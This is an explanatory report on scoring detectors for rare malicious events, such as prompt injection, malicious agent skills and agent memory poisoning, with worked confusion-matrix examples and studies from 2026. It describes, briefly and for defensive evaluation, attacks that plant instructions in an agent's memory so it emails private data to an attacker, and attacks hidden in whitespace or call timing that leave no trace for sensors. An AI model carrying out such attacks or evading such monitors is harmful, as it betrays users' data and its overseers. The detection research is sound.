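# Class support in the evaluation of detectors for rare malicious events: which metrics are undefined, which are unreliable, and how many examples to require

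## What counts are needed to score a detector?

In computer security, a detector is a program that sorts events, such as emails, files or network connections, by the threat they pose. As AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software) have spread, developers have built detectors for new kinds of events. Some look for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page or document so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. Others scan agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a new procedure, or check the record of an agent's actions for signs that it has gone beyond what its user allowed. Detectors are run to find harmful events, which are very rare in most of these settings.

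The simplest detectors use two labels, benign and malicious. Some add a third, suspicious, for events that deserve a warning but not a block. ClawHub, the public hub where users of the OpenClaw agent find skills, uses all three. When OpenClaw announced that the scanning service VirusTotal would check every published skill, it said the hub would approve benign skills automatically, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block the download of malicious ones. A malicious skill therefore stays available with a warning if the scanner labels it suspicious, and without one if the scanner labels it benign.

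To find out how often a detector errs, an evaluator runs it on a test set of events whose true classes have already been established by other means, then compares the detector's labels with the true ones. True labels are hard to establish. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined 157 skills from public registries that an earlier study had labelled malicious. They confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 to be benign, and classed the other 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. Under the old labels, a detector that correctly passed the 34 benign skills would have been scored as missing 34 malicious ones.

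Excluding the doubtful cases is open to objection. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that reliable labels are typically unavailable for malware and network attacks. They still advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, because the test set then no longer resembles the events the detector will encounter. Yang and colleagues explain that they excluded theirs because the six detectors they studied do not explicitly distinguish such categories, but one of the six, ClawHub's own rule-based engine, does return a verdict of "suspicious".

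### Ten thousand sessions

In a hypothetical example, a detector checks the logs of 10,000 agent sessions in month A, and reviewers then label every session correctly.

| Month A: true class | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,880 | 80 | 20 | 9,980 |
| Suspicious | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 9,884 | 86 | 30 | 10,000 |

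Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Each row holds the sessions of one true class and each column the sessions that received one label, so the correct decisions lie on the diagonal. (Not everyone prints it this way round. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the predictions in the rows, and a reader who divides by the wrong total will get precision where recall was wanted.)

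Each row total is a class support, the number of test examples whose true label is that class: 9,980 for benign, 8 for suspicious, and 12 for malicious. The documentation of *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a function in the standard Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses "support" in the same sense. Prevalence is the share of events that truly belong to a class, so the prevalence of malicious sessions in month A is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. Opitz uses "prevalence" for the count itself, which matters when comparing formulas.

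Most of the usual metrics come from two-class problems. To apply them to three classes, the evaluator picks one class as the target and merges the other two, then repeats this for each class in turn. This method is called one-vs-rest, and scikit-learn's *multilabel_confusion_matrix* does the splitting automatically. With malicious as the target, the 9 malicious sessions that the detector labelled malicious are true positives, and the other 3 malicious sessions are false negatives. The 21 other sessions that it labelled malicious, 20 benign and 1 suspicious, are false positives. The remaining 9,967 sessions are true negatives.

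| Target class | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,880 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| Suspicious | 4 | 82 | 4 | 9,910 |
| Malicious | 9 | 21 | 3 | 9,967 |

Merging the benign and suspicious classes loses some detail. The detector labeled two of the three missed malicious sessions suspicious, so an analyst may well have looked at them, but they still count as full misses. The 9,967 true negatives for the malicious class also include 83 sessions that the detector mislabeled (80 benign sessions marked suspicious and 3 suspicious sessions marked benign). These count as true negatives only because they were not malicious and the detector did not label them malicious.

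### The metrics

Recall is the share of a class's members that the detector labels correctly (true positives / (true positives + false negatives)). This report calls recall for the suspicious class "suspicious recall". Precision is the share of events labelled as a class that belong to it (true positives / (true positives + false positives)). The false positive rate is the share of events outside a class that the detector labels as belonging to it (false positives / (false positives + true negatives)). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R).

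| Class | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,880/9,980 = 0.990 | 9,880/9,884 = 0.9996 | 4/20 = 0.200 | 0.995 |
| Suspicious | 4/8 = 0.500 | 4/86 = 0.047 | 82/9,992 = 0.0082 | 0.085 |
| Malicious | 9/12 = 0.750 | 9/30 = 0.300 | 21/9,988 = 0.0021 | 0.429 |

In the last row, the detector caught three quarters of the attacks, and of every ten sessions it labeled malicious, three were malicious. The suspicious label did much worse, since 80 of the 86 sessions that received it were harmless. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall when they differ widely, so the suspicious class scores only 0.085 despite a recall of one half.

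Some detectors also assign each event a probability of being malicious. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated detector gives each of 200 sessions a 5% chance of being malicious, about ten of them are malicious.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all events that receive the correct label. In month A, it is (9,880 + 4 + 9) / 10,000 = 0.9893.

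A rule that labels every session benign without reading it is right on 9,980 of 10,000 sessions, an accuracy of 0.998. This is higher than the detector's accuracy, even though the rule finds none of the 12 attacks. The detector scores lower because it mislabels 100 benign sessions and gets 13 suspicious and malicious ones right, and accuracy weighs all sessions equally.

It has long been known that accuracy can mislead when events are rare. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley's forecasts still contained information, since he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes (a recall of 0.55) and 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came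 true (a precision of 0.28). The philosopher C. S. Peirce soon proposed a score that amounts to recall minus the false positive rate, which gives Finley 0.523 and the constant "no tornado" forecast zero. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who offered another such score, doubted that any single number was enough to evaluate forecasts of three or more kinds of event, and the same concern applies to detectors with three labels.

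Accuracy can also rank a detector that finds no attacks above one that finds them all when the attack data is real. *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (2025) compares 28 classifiers on records of Heartbleed, an attack that reads private data out of a server's memory, mixed into a large body of other traffic. ZeroR, which always predicts the most common class, had an accuracy of 99.978% and a recall of zero on the attacks. BayesNet found every attack but had a slightly lower accuracy of 99.976%.

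Accuracy can stay high when a detector gets worse, just as it can when the detector fails completely. Arp and colleagues trained and tested an Android malware detector on two datasets that shared the same 10,000 benign apps but drew their 1,000 malicious apps from different markets. Recall was 0.964 on the first dataset and 0.846 on the second, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. Only one app in eleven was malicious, so a loss of twelve points in recall could lower accuracy by little more than one point. In month A, about one session in 830 is malicious. The detector caught 9 malicious sessions out of 10,000 sessions in total, so missing those as well would lower its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

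### Each metric has its own denominator

Accuracy is the only metric in the table above that uses the commonly quoted size of the test set as its denominator. The denominator is the number of true members of the class for recall, the number of events that received the label for precision, and the number of events outside the class for the false positive rate. For the malicious class in month A, these denominators are 12, 30 and 9,988. In a test set of 10,000 sessions, malicious recall is therefore calculated from only 12 sessions and suspicious recall from only 8.

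Enlarging a test set may not improve the estimate of the metric that matters. If the evaluator added 90,000 benign sessions to month A, the false positive rate would be based on almost 100,000 events, but malicious recall would still be 9/12. Precision would change, because more benign sessions bring more false alarms. In the original month A data, catching one more of the 12 attacks would have raised recall from 0.75 to 0.83, while one more false alarm would have raised the false positive rate by 0.0001.

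Even large public datasets can contain very few records of a given attack. CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated network traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, has one afternoon session of 288,602 records. According to *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025), only 36 of them belong to the infiltration attack that the session is meant to represent. The whole collection has 21 records of SQL injection, an attack on databases, and 11 of Heartbleed. The comparison of 28 classifiers used the Heartbleed part of this collection, and every recall in it is 0, 90.9 or 100%. With only 11 records, a classifier that misses one has a recall of 90.9%, so the nine-point gap between the good classifiers and the perfect ones comes from a single record.

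The denominator of precision is the number of events the detector flags, so unlike the denominator of recall, it depends on the detector. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own engine blocked 66 of 886 malicious skills and none of 591 benign ones, which gives a precision of 66/66, or 1.0, and a recall of 66/886, or 0.074. A detector that flags only the most blatant cases can reach a precision of 1.0 with very few flags. Reporting precision alone would make this engine look like the best of the group, even though it missed over 90% of the malicious skills.

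A small denominator is also easy to overlook when the test set is large. With benign as the target class, the false positive rate in month A is 4/20, because the detector passed 4 of the 20 sessions that were not benign. Although it is based on only 20 events, this rate may be the most important number in the table for an operator, because nobody will examine those four sessions.

### Undefined and unreliable

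A metric with a small denominator is unreliable, but it is undefined only when the denominator is zero. Recall is undefined when the test set has no true member of the class, and precision is undefined when the detector never assigns the label. For example, the rule that calls everything benign has a malicious recall of 0/12 in month A, a valid score of zero that reflects its failure to detect any malicious events. Its malicious precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

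An unreliable metric has a value, but it rests on so few events that another month's sample could easily have produced a very different one. The malicious recall of 9/12 is an example. Google cautions in its teaching material that recall and precision become less meaningful when the data contain only one or two actual positives, as does the false positive rate when there are only one or two actual negatives. Recall measured on twelve positives is also unreliable, and a confidence interval is needed to show how unreliable.

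In month B the same detector handles another 10,000 sessions, and this time no attack occurs.

| Month B: true class | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,892 | 80 | 20 | 9,992 |
| Suspicious | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,895 | 84 | 21 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is 9,896/10,000, slightly higher than in month A. Malicious recall is 0/0. The detector may catch attacks as well as it did the month before, or it may no longer catch any, and these 10,000 sessions would look the same either way.

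## Which metrics cannot be measured when a class is absent?

Month B has no malicious sessions, so several of the metrics computed for month A are undefined for month B. Which ones depends on their formulas. A larger sample can fix this in some cases but not others, depending on why the class is empty.

### How a class comes to be empty

The simplest reason for a sample to contain no attacks is chance. If each event is malicious with probability p, independently of the rest, a sample of n events contains no attack with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 random events contain one attack on average, but 0.999^1000 is 0.37, so more than a third of such samples contain none. To reduce that risk to 5%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 events at a prevalence of 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. Even a sample of 3,000 events at 0.1% has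 a 42% chance of containing two attacks or fewer.

Chance variation among independent sessions does not explain the lack of attacks in month B. At month A's prevalence of 0.12%, the probability of finding no attacks in 10,000 independent sessions is about six in a million. Either attackers were inactive that month, or attacks are not independent. If attacks come in campaigns of six related sessions, with an average of two campaigns a month, the probability of a month without attacks is e^(−2), or about 14%.

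A class can also go missing when an evaluator splits a test set that contains both. In cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into parts called folds and tests the detector on each fold after training it on the others. If month A's 12 attacks are assigned at random to five folds, there is a 32% chance that at least one fold has no attacks. With ten folds, the chance is 99%. Stratified splitting, which spreads each class evenly across the folds, prevents this if there are at least as many attacks as folds. But to test how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, an evaluator has to keep each attack family or data source on one side of the split, and some parts may then contain only one class, however large the whole dataset is.

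King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They collected 4,047 agent sessions, recording each agent's transcript and the calls its tools made to the operating system. One of their evaluations holds out a whole family of attacks at a time. The seven folds they score contain between 35 and 508 malicious sessions each. The remaining 421 sessions contain no malicious positives, and they never use these sessions as a held-out test fold.

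Some groups in King and colleagues' study have no positives for reasons other than chance. In three of the 17 attack scenarios, two of them chains of several steps, the agent refused the harmful action every time, so no attack was completed. Other attacks, such as messages hidden in whitespace or in the timing of calls, leave no trace in either kind of evidence. King and colleagues label a session malicious only if the recorded evidence matches the attack's intended effect, so they count these sessions as negatives. More sessions of the same kind would add no positives. Leaving these groups out of the scoring is sound, since most of the usual metrics would be undefined on them, but it means that the study's best result on held-out families, an AUROC of 0.922, covers only attacks that the agent carried out and the sensors could register.

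Resampling can also leave a class with no examples. To estimate uncertainty, King and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times with replacement, keeping related sessions together. In five of the resamples, at least one fold had no examples of one class, and they computed their intervals from the other 995. Dropping five resamples hardly changes an interval. But if month A's 12 attacks came from two campaigns, about one resample in seven would contain no attacks, and an interval computed from the rest would describe only resamples with at least one attack.

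Splitting by source has a similar effect in *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector that scores an agent skill from the text of its instruction file. The main test set has 1,947 skills from eleven sources, many of them collections of attacks that other researchers had published. Both classes are large overall, with 447 benign and 1,500 malicious skills, but only four of the eleven sources contain both.

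| Sources in the test set | Benign skills | Malicious skills | Recall by source | False positive rate by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with both classes | 445 | 353 | Defined | Defined |
| Six with malicious skills only | 0 | 1,147 | Defined | 0/0, undefined |
| One with benign skills only (SkillTrojan) | 2 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | Defined, on two skills |

One of the six is a source called Agent Skill Malware, which has 0 benign and 7 malicious test skills, so the test cannot measure the detector's false positive rate on that source. Huang and colleagues leave a cell blank in their breakdown by source when it would rest on fewer than five records, and they average recall over nine sources and the false positive rate over four. Only three sources count towards both averages (79.1% recall, 5.0% false positives), which matters when comparing them.

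A class can also disappear, less noticeably, when evaluators filter out doubtful labels. King and colleagues dropped 396 sessions in which the agent used the poisoned material but the recorded evidence did not confirm the attack. In the fold for command injection, they removed 225 sessions this way and kept 264 malicious ones. No class disappeared, because the folds were large. The risk is greater for a detector with three labels, since removing every doubtful event may remove the whole suspicious class.

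Finally, the data often come from a source that supplies only one class. A team that writes attacks to test a detector produces only malicious examples, while a company that saves its ordinary logs gets benign events with few or no attacks among them.

### What the formulas leave

The table below covers four situations, with malicious as the target class. TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. "Benign" here includes the suspicious events.

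The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector fails to label malicious. Negative predictive value is the share of events not labelled malicious that are not malicious. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

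Two more metrics, AUROC and average precision, use the detector's scores and ignore its labels. To compute AUROC, the evaluator pairs every attack with every benign event and takes the share of pairs in which the attack scores higher, counting a tie as half. To compute average precision, the evaluator ranks all events from highest score to lowest, calculates the precision at each attack's rank, and averages these values.

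An entry is marked "fixed" if every detector for which the metric is defined gets the same value, and "informative" if another detector could have scored differently on the same test set.

| Metric | No malicious examples (TP = FN = 0) | No benign examples (FP = TN = 0) | No malicious predictions (TP = FP = 0) | Neither malicious examples nor malicious predictions (TP = FN = FP = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
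| Recall: TP/(TP + FN) | 0/0, undefined | Informative | 0/FN = 0, informative | 0/0, undefined |
| Miss rate: FN/(TP + FN) | 0/0, undefined | Informative | FN/FN = 1, informative | 0/0, undefined |
| Precision: TP/(TP + FP) | 0/FP = 0, fixed | TP/TP = 1, fixed | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined |
| F1: 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0/FP = 0, fixed | 2TP/(2TP + FN), informative | 0/FN = 0, informative | 0/0, undefined |
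| False positive rate: FP/(FP + TN) | Informative | 0/0, undefined | 0/TN = 0, informative | 0/TN = 0, informative |
| Negative predictive value: TN/(TN + FN) | TN/TN = 1, fixed | 0/FN = 0, fixed | Informative | TN/TN = 1, fixed |
| Balanced accuracy: (recall + true negative rate)/2 | Undefined, no recall | Undefined, no true negative rate | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, informative | Undefined, no recall |
| MCC: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined |
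| AUROC: correctly ordered pairs / all pairs | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined | Informative | 0/0, undefined |
| Average precision: sum of precision at each attack / number of attacks | 0/0, undefined | 1, fixed | Informative | 0/0, undefined |

The fixed entries are easier to misread than the undefined ones because they look like results. In month B, the test set contained no attacks and the detector labelled 21 sessions malicious, so its malicious precision is 0/21, or zero. Any detector that flagged at least one session would have scored the same, even if it flagged all 10,000. A perfect detector would have flagged nothing, so its precision would be undefined (0/0).

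Negative predictive value is misleadingly high when there are no attacks. In month A it is 9,967/9,970, or 0.9997, because the detector missed 3 attacks. In month B, which had no attacks to miss, it is 9,979/9,979, or 1, and any detector that left at least one session unflagged would have scored the same. From month A to month B, precision falls from 0.30 to 0 and negative predictive value rises to 1, although the detector has not changed and its false positive rate is 0.0021 in both months.

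F1 is undefined in month B if it is computed as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because recall is undefined. If it is computed from counts, as in the table, it is 0/21, or zero. The two formulas agree whenever precision and recall both exist and at least one is above zero, so authors use them interchangeably, and two correct programs can report different results for month B. Software may also print a number where the formula gives 0/0. When there are no benign examples, F1 does vary with the detector, but it equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so it adds no information beyond recall. It can look better than recall, though, since a detector that catches half of the attacks has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

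A detector that never predicts malicious has a recall of zero. This is a real failure, like that of a rule that calls everything benign, but the threshold may be the only cause. If the detector scores every attack higher than every benign event, AUROC and average precision are both 1, yet the detector will still miss every attack if its threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold fixes this. If AUROC is near 0.5 instead, no threshold will help much.

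Some metrics can still be computed when a class is absent. Suspicious recall in month B is still 4/8. The false positive rate with benign as the target was 4/20 in month A and is 3/8 in month B, but the month B rate covers only suspicious sessions, so an operator would be wrong to read it as the share of dangerous sessions that the detector let through.

### What a one-sided test still supports

Benign data alone are enough to measure the false positive rate and the alert load, which is the number of events people have to review. In month B the detector labelled 21 sessions malicious and 84 suspicious, which leaves 105 to review, or three to four a day. When attacks are rare, this is close to the load in a month with attacks, such as month A, which produced 116 sessions to review.

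With only benign data, the evaluator can also choose a threshold that keeps false alarms under a ceiling, but cannot see how many attacks that threshold misses. For example, King and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3-80B, to judge 731 attacks that came through tampered tool servers and 1,140 sessions that they counted as negatives. At its usual threshold, the model caught 73.2% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 7.3%. When they raised the threshold to keep false positives under 5%, recall fell to 0.7%, because so many sessions had the same score that the threshold could not separate them. The false positive rate fell to zero, so an evaluator with only benign data would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of recall.

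A detector that has learned nothing useful can pass a benign-only test for the same reason. Huang and colleagues used a general model that judges whether a text supports a statement to classify skills as malicious or benign, before training it on skills. It flagged none of the 447 benign skills in the main test set, but it caught only 4.2% of the malicious ones. Benign data alone do not reveal that failure, and they include no attacks for checking the calibration of the model's probabilities.

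With only malicious data, one can measure recall, both overall and for each attack family that has enough examples, but cannot distinguish a good detector from one that flags everything. King and colleagues adapted the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches Linux systems for suspicious activity, and applied them to their sessions. Every session triggered at least one rule, because the rules flag ordinary agent behaviour such as starting a command shell. Falco's recall and false positive rate were therefore both 100%. If King and colleagues had collected only attacks, Falco would have had perfect recall and precision.

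Something similar happened to SkillScreen on one source. SkillFortifyBench contributes 90 benign and 90 malicious skills to a second test, in which every source is new to the detector. All 180 skills are built from a single template, and the benign and malicious ones differ only in their commands. For example, one benign skill reports free disk space, while its malicious counterpart deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 in each of its five training runs. Its recall on this source is therefore 100%, and without the benign skills nobody would have known that the detector was reacting to the template.

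If a source has no benign examples, a false positive rate borrowed from another source may be accurate or may be wrong by a factor of ten, and there is no way to check it on the source itself. Huang and colleagues found that SkillScreen flagged 3.3% of benign skills when the benign training and test skills came from the same sources, and 36.0% when the test sources were new. In a stricter screening setup, with thresholds set on benign skills from familiar sources, the detector flagged between 8% and 11% of benign skills from those sources and between 56% and 64% from the new ones. GPT-5.5, a general language model prompted to judge the same skills, had a much steadier false positive rate, at 0.7% in the first test and 0.9% in the second, although its recall dropped from 72.1% to 42.8%.

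An evaluator who has separate collections of attacks and benign events can still combine them if they are careful. Recall uses only the attacks and the false positive rate uses only the benign events, so each is as reliable as the collection it is computed from. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. AUROC needs more care because it compares events across the two collections, so any difference between them, even one unrelated to attacks, can look like detection ability.

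*When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a case of this in CIC-MalMem-2022, a public dataset of features taken from computers' memory. Its 58,596 records are split evenly between benign and malicious, so both classes have ample support. Yet a single feature related to the population of host machines separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.997, even for malware families the model had not seen in training.

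### Benign classes in name only

A class can have labelled examples and still be unusable for evaluation. Chudasama and colleagues studied this in MalVol-25, a collection of memory snapshots from Windows computers in which the benign label comes from the name of the folder where a snapshot was stored. They used a fixed set of rules to check the supposedly clean snapshots for signs of compromise, such as code injected into another program's memory. The results contradicted the benign label for every snapshot, 15 of 15 in one count and 18 of 18 in another. Signs of code injection and of contact with an attacker's server were on average more common in the snapshots labelled benign than in the infected ones.

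This does not show that the computers were infected, and the authors describe the benign class as unverified, not compromised. Security software injects code into other programs for legitimate reasons. Copying the memory of a running computer takes time, so the copy can contain inconsistencies that look like tampering. Some of the machines may also have been infected. The collection has no independent record of their state, so how much each explanation contributes cannot be determined.

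If the folder names are correct, the rules wrongly flagged all 15 clean snapshots, a false positive rate of 100%. If a snapshot counts as benign only when the rules do not flag it, no benign snapshots remain and the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. This second criterion is also circular, because it removes every false positive the rules could produce. To get a usable rate, the builders of the collection would have to establish the state of the machines by other means, for example by rebuilding them from media known to be clean.

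The study also shows how coarse AUROC becomes when a class is barely present. In one evaluation, each fold contains a single infected snapshot and its supposedly clean partner, so the fold's AUROC can only be 1, 0.5 or 0. Over 14 folds, the study's trained model ordered nine pairs correctly, tied on four and got one wrong, for a mean of 0.786. A simple statistical model built on the rules got eleven right and three wrong, which gives the same mean even though the two models behaved differently. Both results also depend on benign labels that have not been verified.

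In other studies the negative class is genuine but suited to a different question. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, so that the agent later retrieves it and, for example, emails private data to the attacker. The detector reads the log of the agent's tool calls and relies mainly on whether the agent retrieved something from memory before sending a message.

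This detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 at separating attacks that succeeded from attacks that failed, all within sessions where the memory had been poisoned. Both groups had plenty of members, so the metric was well defined. But the benign class needed to measure false alarms on normal traffic was empty, because the comparison included no ordinary sessions.

Leong then measured the missing false positive rate on harmless sessions in which an agent uses its memory to send a message, for example to a colleague whose address it has stored. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 runs, the rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. Among the harmless runs in which the agent retrieved something before sending, it was 100%. In a smaller test using LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, the detector flagged all 60 harmless sessions. These sessions and successful attacks produce the same sequence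 of steps in the log, so a detector that looks only at the sequence cannot distinguish them.

As a fix, Leong tried flagging mail to outside recipients, but this flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. Requiring both signs still flagged 45% of them. In the current version of the paper, Leong withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the retrieval pattern as a first filter, and describes the pattern as necessary for an attack to work but also present in harmless sessions.

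## What do software and averages report when a metric is undefined?

A program that computes 0/0 can stop with an error, return a substitute number, or return a marker for a missing value. The choice matters because evaluators often look only at an average over classes, and they may not be able to tell from it whether a substitute number was included.

In scikit-learn, the *zero_division* setting determines what the precision, recall and F1 functions return when the metric is undefined. By default, they return 0 and issue a warning. Setting it to 0 gives the same number without the warning, and setting it to 1 gives a perfect score. Since version 1.3, it can also be set to NaN ("not a number"), the standard code for a missing numerical value. The functions leave NaN values out of any average they compute.

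In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *recall_score*, six events all belong to class 0, and the classifier labels three of them correctly and assigns the others to classes 1 and 2. The recall of class 0 is 0.5 under every setting. Classes 1 and 2 have no true members, so their recall is 0, 1 or NaN depending on the setting, and the plain average over the three classes is 0.17, 0.83 or 0.5 respectively.

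### Macro recall in month B

A macro average is the plain average of a metric over classes. It gives a class with 8 examples the same weight as one with 9,992, so people who care about rare classes use it. Because of this equal weighting, one missing class can change the result a lot.

| Test | Treatment of malicious recall | Calculation | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month A | Measured, 9/12 | (0.990 + 0.500 + 0.750) / 3 | 0.747 |
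| Month B | Counted as 0 | (0.990 + 0.500 + 0) / 3 | 0.497 |
| Month B | Counted as 1 | (0.990 + 0.500 + 1) / 3 | 0.830 |
| Month B | Left out | (0.990 + 0.500) / 2 | 0.745 |

The detector is the same in all four rows, but under the default setting its macro recall seems to have dropped by 0.25 since month A, to 0.497. It would also have scored 0.497 in month A if it had missed all 12 attacks, and 0.830 if it had caught them all. The two substitutes therefore give the lowest and highest macro recall it could have had if there had been attacks to find.

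Leaving the malicious class out of the average gives the same result as assuming that malicious recall equals the mean of the other two recalls, 0.745. The detector appears steady because its malicious recall in month A, 0.75, happens to be very close to that mean. If it had caught only 2 of the 12 attacks in month A, its macro recall that month would have been 0.552, and leaving the class out in month B would have made the detector appear to improve greatly.

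The setting affects metrics differently. In month B, malicious precision is zero, and so is malicious F1, which scikit-learn computes from the counts. With the NaN option, macro recall in month B therefore averages two classes, while macro precision (0.349) and macro F1 (0.361) average three. All three can appear in the same row of a results table.

A weighted average avoids the problem by weighting each class by its support, so an empty class does not affect the average under any setting. But weighted recall equals accuracy, here 0.990, and has all of accuracy's faults when events are rare.

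### A class that disappears without a warning

By default, scikit-learn averages over the classes that occur in the true labels or in the predictions. Month B has no truly malicious examples, so the average includes the malicious class only because the detector raised 21 false alarms.

Suppose a second detector never uses the malicious label. It labels those 20 benign sessions suspicious and the one suspicious session benign, and otherwise agrees with the first detector. Its benign and suspicious recalls are the same as the first detector's. Because the program finds only two classes, it never divides by zero, and it reports a macro recall of 0.745 with no warning, compared with 0.497 for the first detector. If the second detector labelled one of those 20 benign sessions malicious, the program would find three classes and the detector's macro recall would also fall to 0.497.

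To prevent this, the evaluator can pass the full list of classes through the *labels* argument. The program then treats the absent class as having zero examples. Both detectors score 0.497 under the default setting and trigger the warning.

### Changes between versions

The result can also depend on the installed software version. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* list a fix to the AUROC function, which now returns NaN with a warning when the true labels contain only one class. The notes list no matching change for average precision. An evaluator who relies on that metric should run the installed function once on a test set without attacks, because if it returns zero there, the result would look like a very poor ranking.

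Soon after the NaN option appeared, scikit-learn release 1.3.2 fixed a bug in the metrics that used it, according to *v1.3.rst* (2023). Scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) added a setting with a different name, *replace_undefined_by*, for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. To reproduce an average over a missing class, readers therefore need to know both the settings and the scikit-learn version.

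### F1 over several folds

An evaluator who tests a detector in several folds can compute a single F1 in more than one way. They can average the F1 scores of the folds, or average precision and recall across folds and compute F1 from the two means. They can also pool the counts by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all folds, then compute F1 once. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compared these methods on a text classifier. In their first example, 15 of 1,504 documents are positive.

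| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Pooled counts | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 58% |

The pooled F1 is 58%. The average of the four F1 scores is 69%, and the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is 73%. No denominator is zero in this example. The results differ because averaging gives every fold the same weight, so the perfect precision in fold 1, based on three flagged documents, counts as much as the 24% precision in fold 3, based on 17 flagged documents.

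In their second example, each of the four folds has four positives, and the classifier flags nothing in one of them. Overall, it finds 10 of the 16 positives and raises no false alarms, for a pooled F1 of 77%. The average F1 across folds is 67% if the evaluator counts the fold with no flags as zero, and 89% if the evaluator skips it because its precision is undefined. But the classifier missed all four positives in that fold (recall 0/4), so skipping it leaves the classifier's worst result out of the average.

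Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times, using classifiers with a true F1 set in advance, to see which method estimated it best. Calculating F1 from counts pooled across folds was almost unbiased. When positives were very rare, counting undefined folds as zero made the average too low, and skipping them made it too high. Averaging F1 across folds was biased even where undefined folds were uncommon, because with few true positives, losing one lowers F1 by more than gaining one raises it.

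Counting undefined scores as zeros in an average can distort comparisons between detectors. It penalises a classifier that sometimes flags nothing in a fold and so, as Forman and Scholz point out, favours classifiers that raise more false alarms.

Months A and B can serve as two folds. Malicious F1 is 0.429 in month A and 0 in month B when computed from counts, so the average is 0.214. An evaluator who skips month B because its recall is undefined reports 0.429. Pooling the two months gives 9 true positives, 42 false positives and 3 false negatives, and an F1 of 18/63, or 0.286. This F1 covers all 20,000 sessions and includes month B's false alarms without requiring a separate score for month B, which had no attacks. The pooled recall of 9/12 still comes entirely from month A.

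For AUROC, Forman and Scholz instead recommend averaging the values from each fold, because classifiers trained for different folds may give scores on different scales. In an example with 38 positives, the folds had AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, a mean of 92%, but merging all the scores into one ranking gave 80%. A detector that is trained once and tested on several parts of a dataset does not have this problem.

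The calculation can also differ between interfaces of the same software. In version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, one interface pooled the counts for F1 and the scores for AUROC across folds, while another averaged both metrics over folds.

### Two conventions from 2026

Researchers who study language models' written reasoning have had to choose their own conventions. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can read it for signs of unwanted influence. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitoring still works after training has shortened the reasoning. In one experiment, they added a cue to medical questions, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues believe a particular wrong answer.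 The monitor then judged from the reasoning alone whether the cue had influenced the answer.

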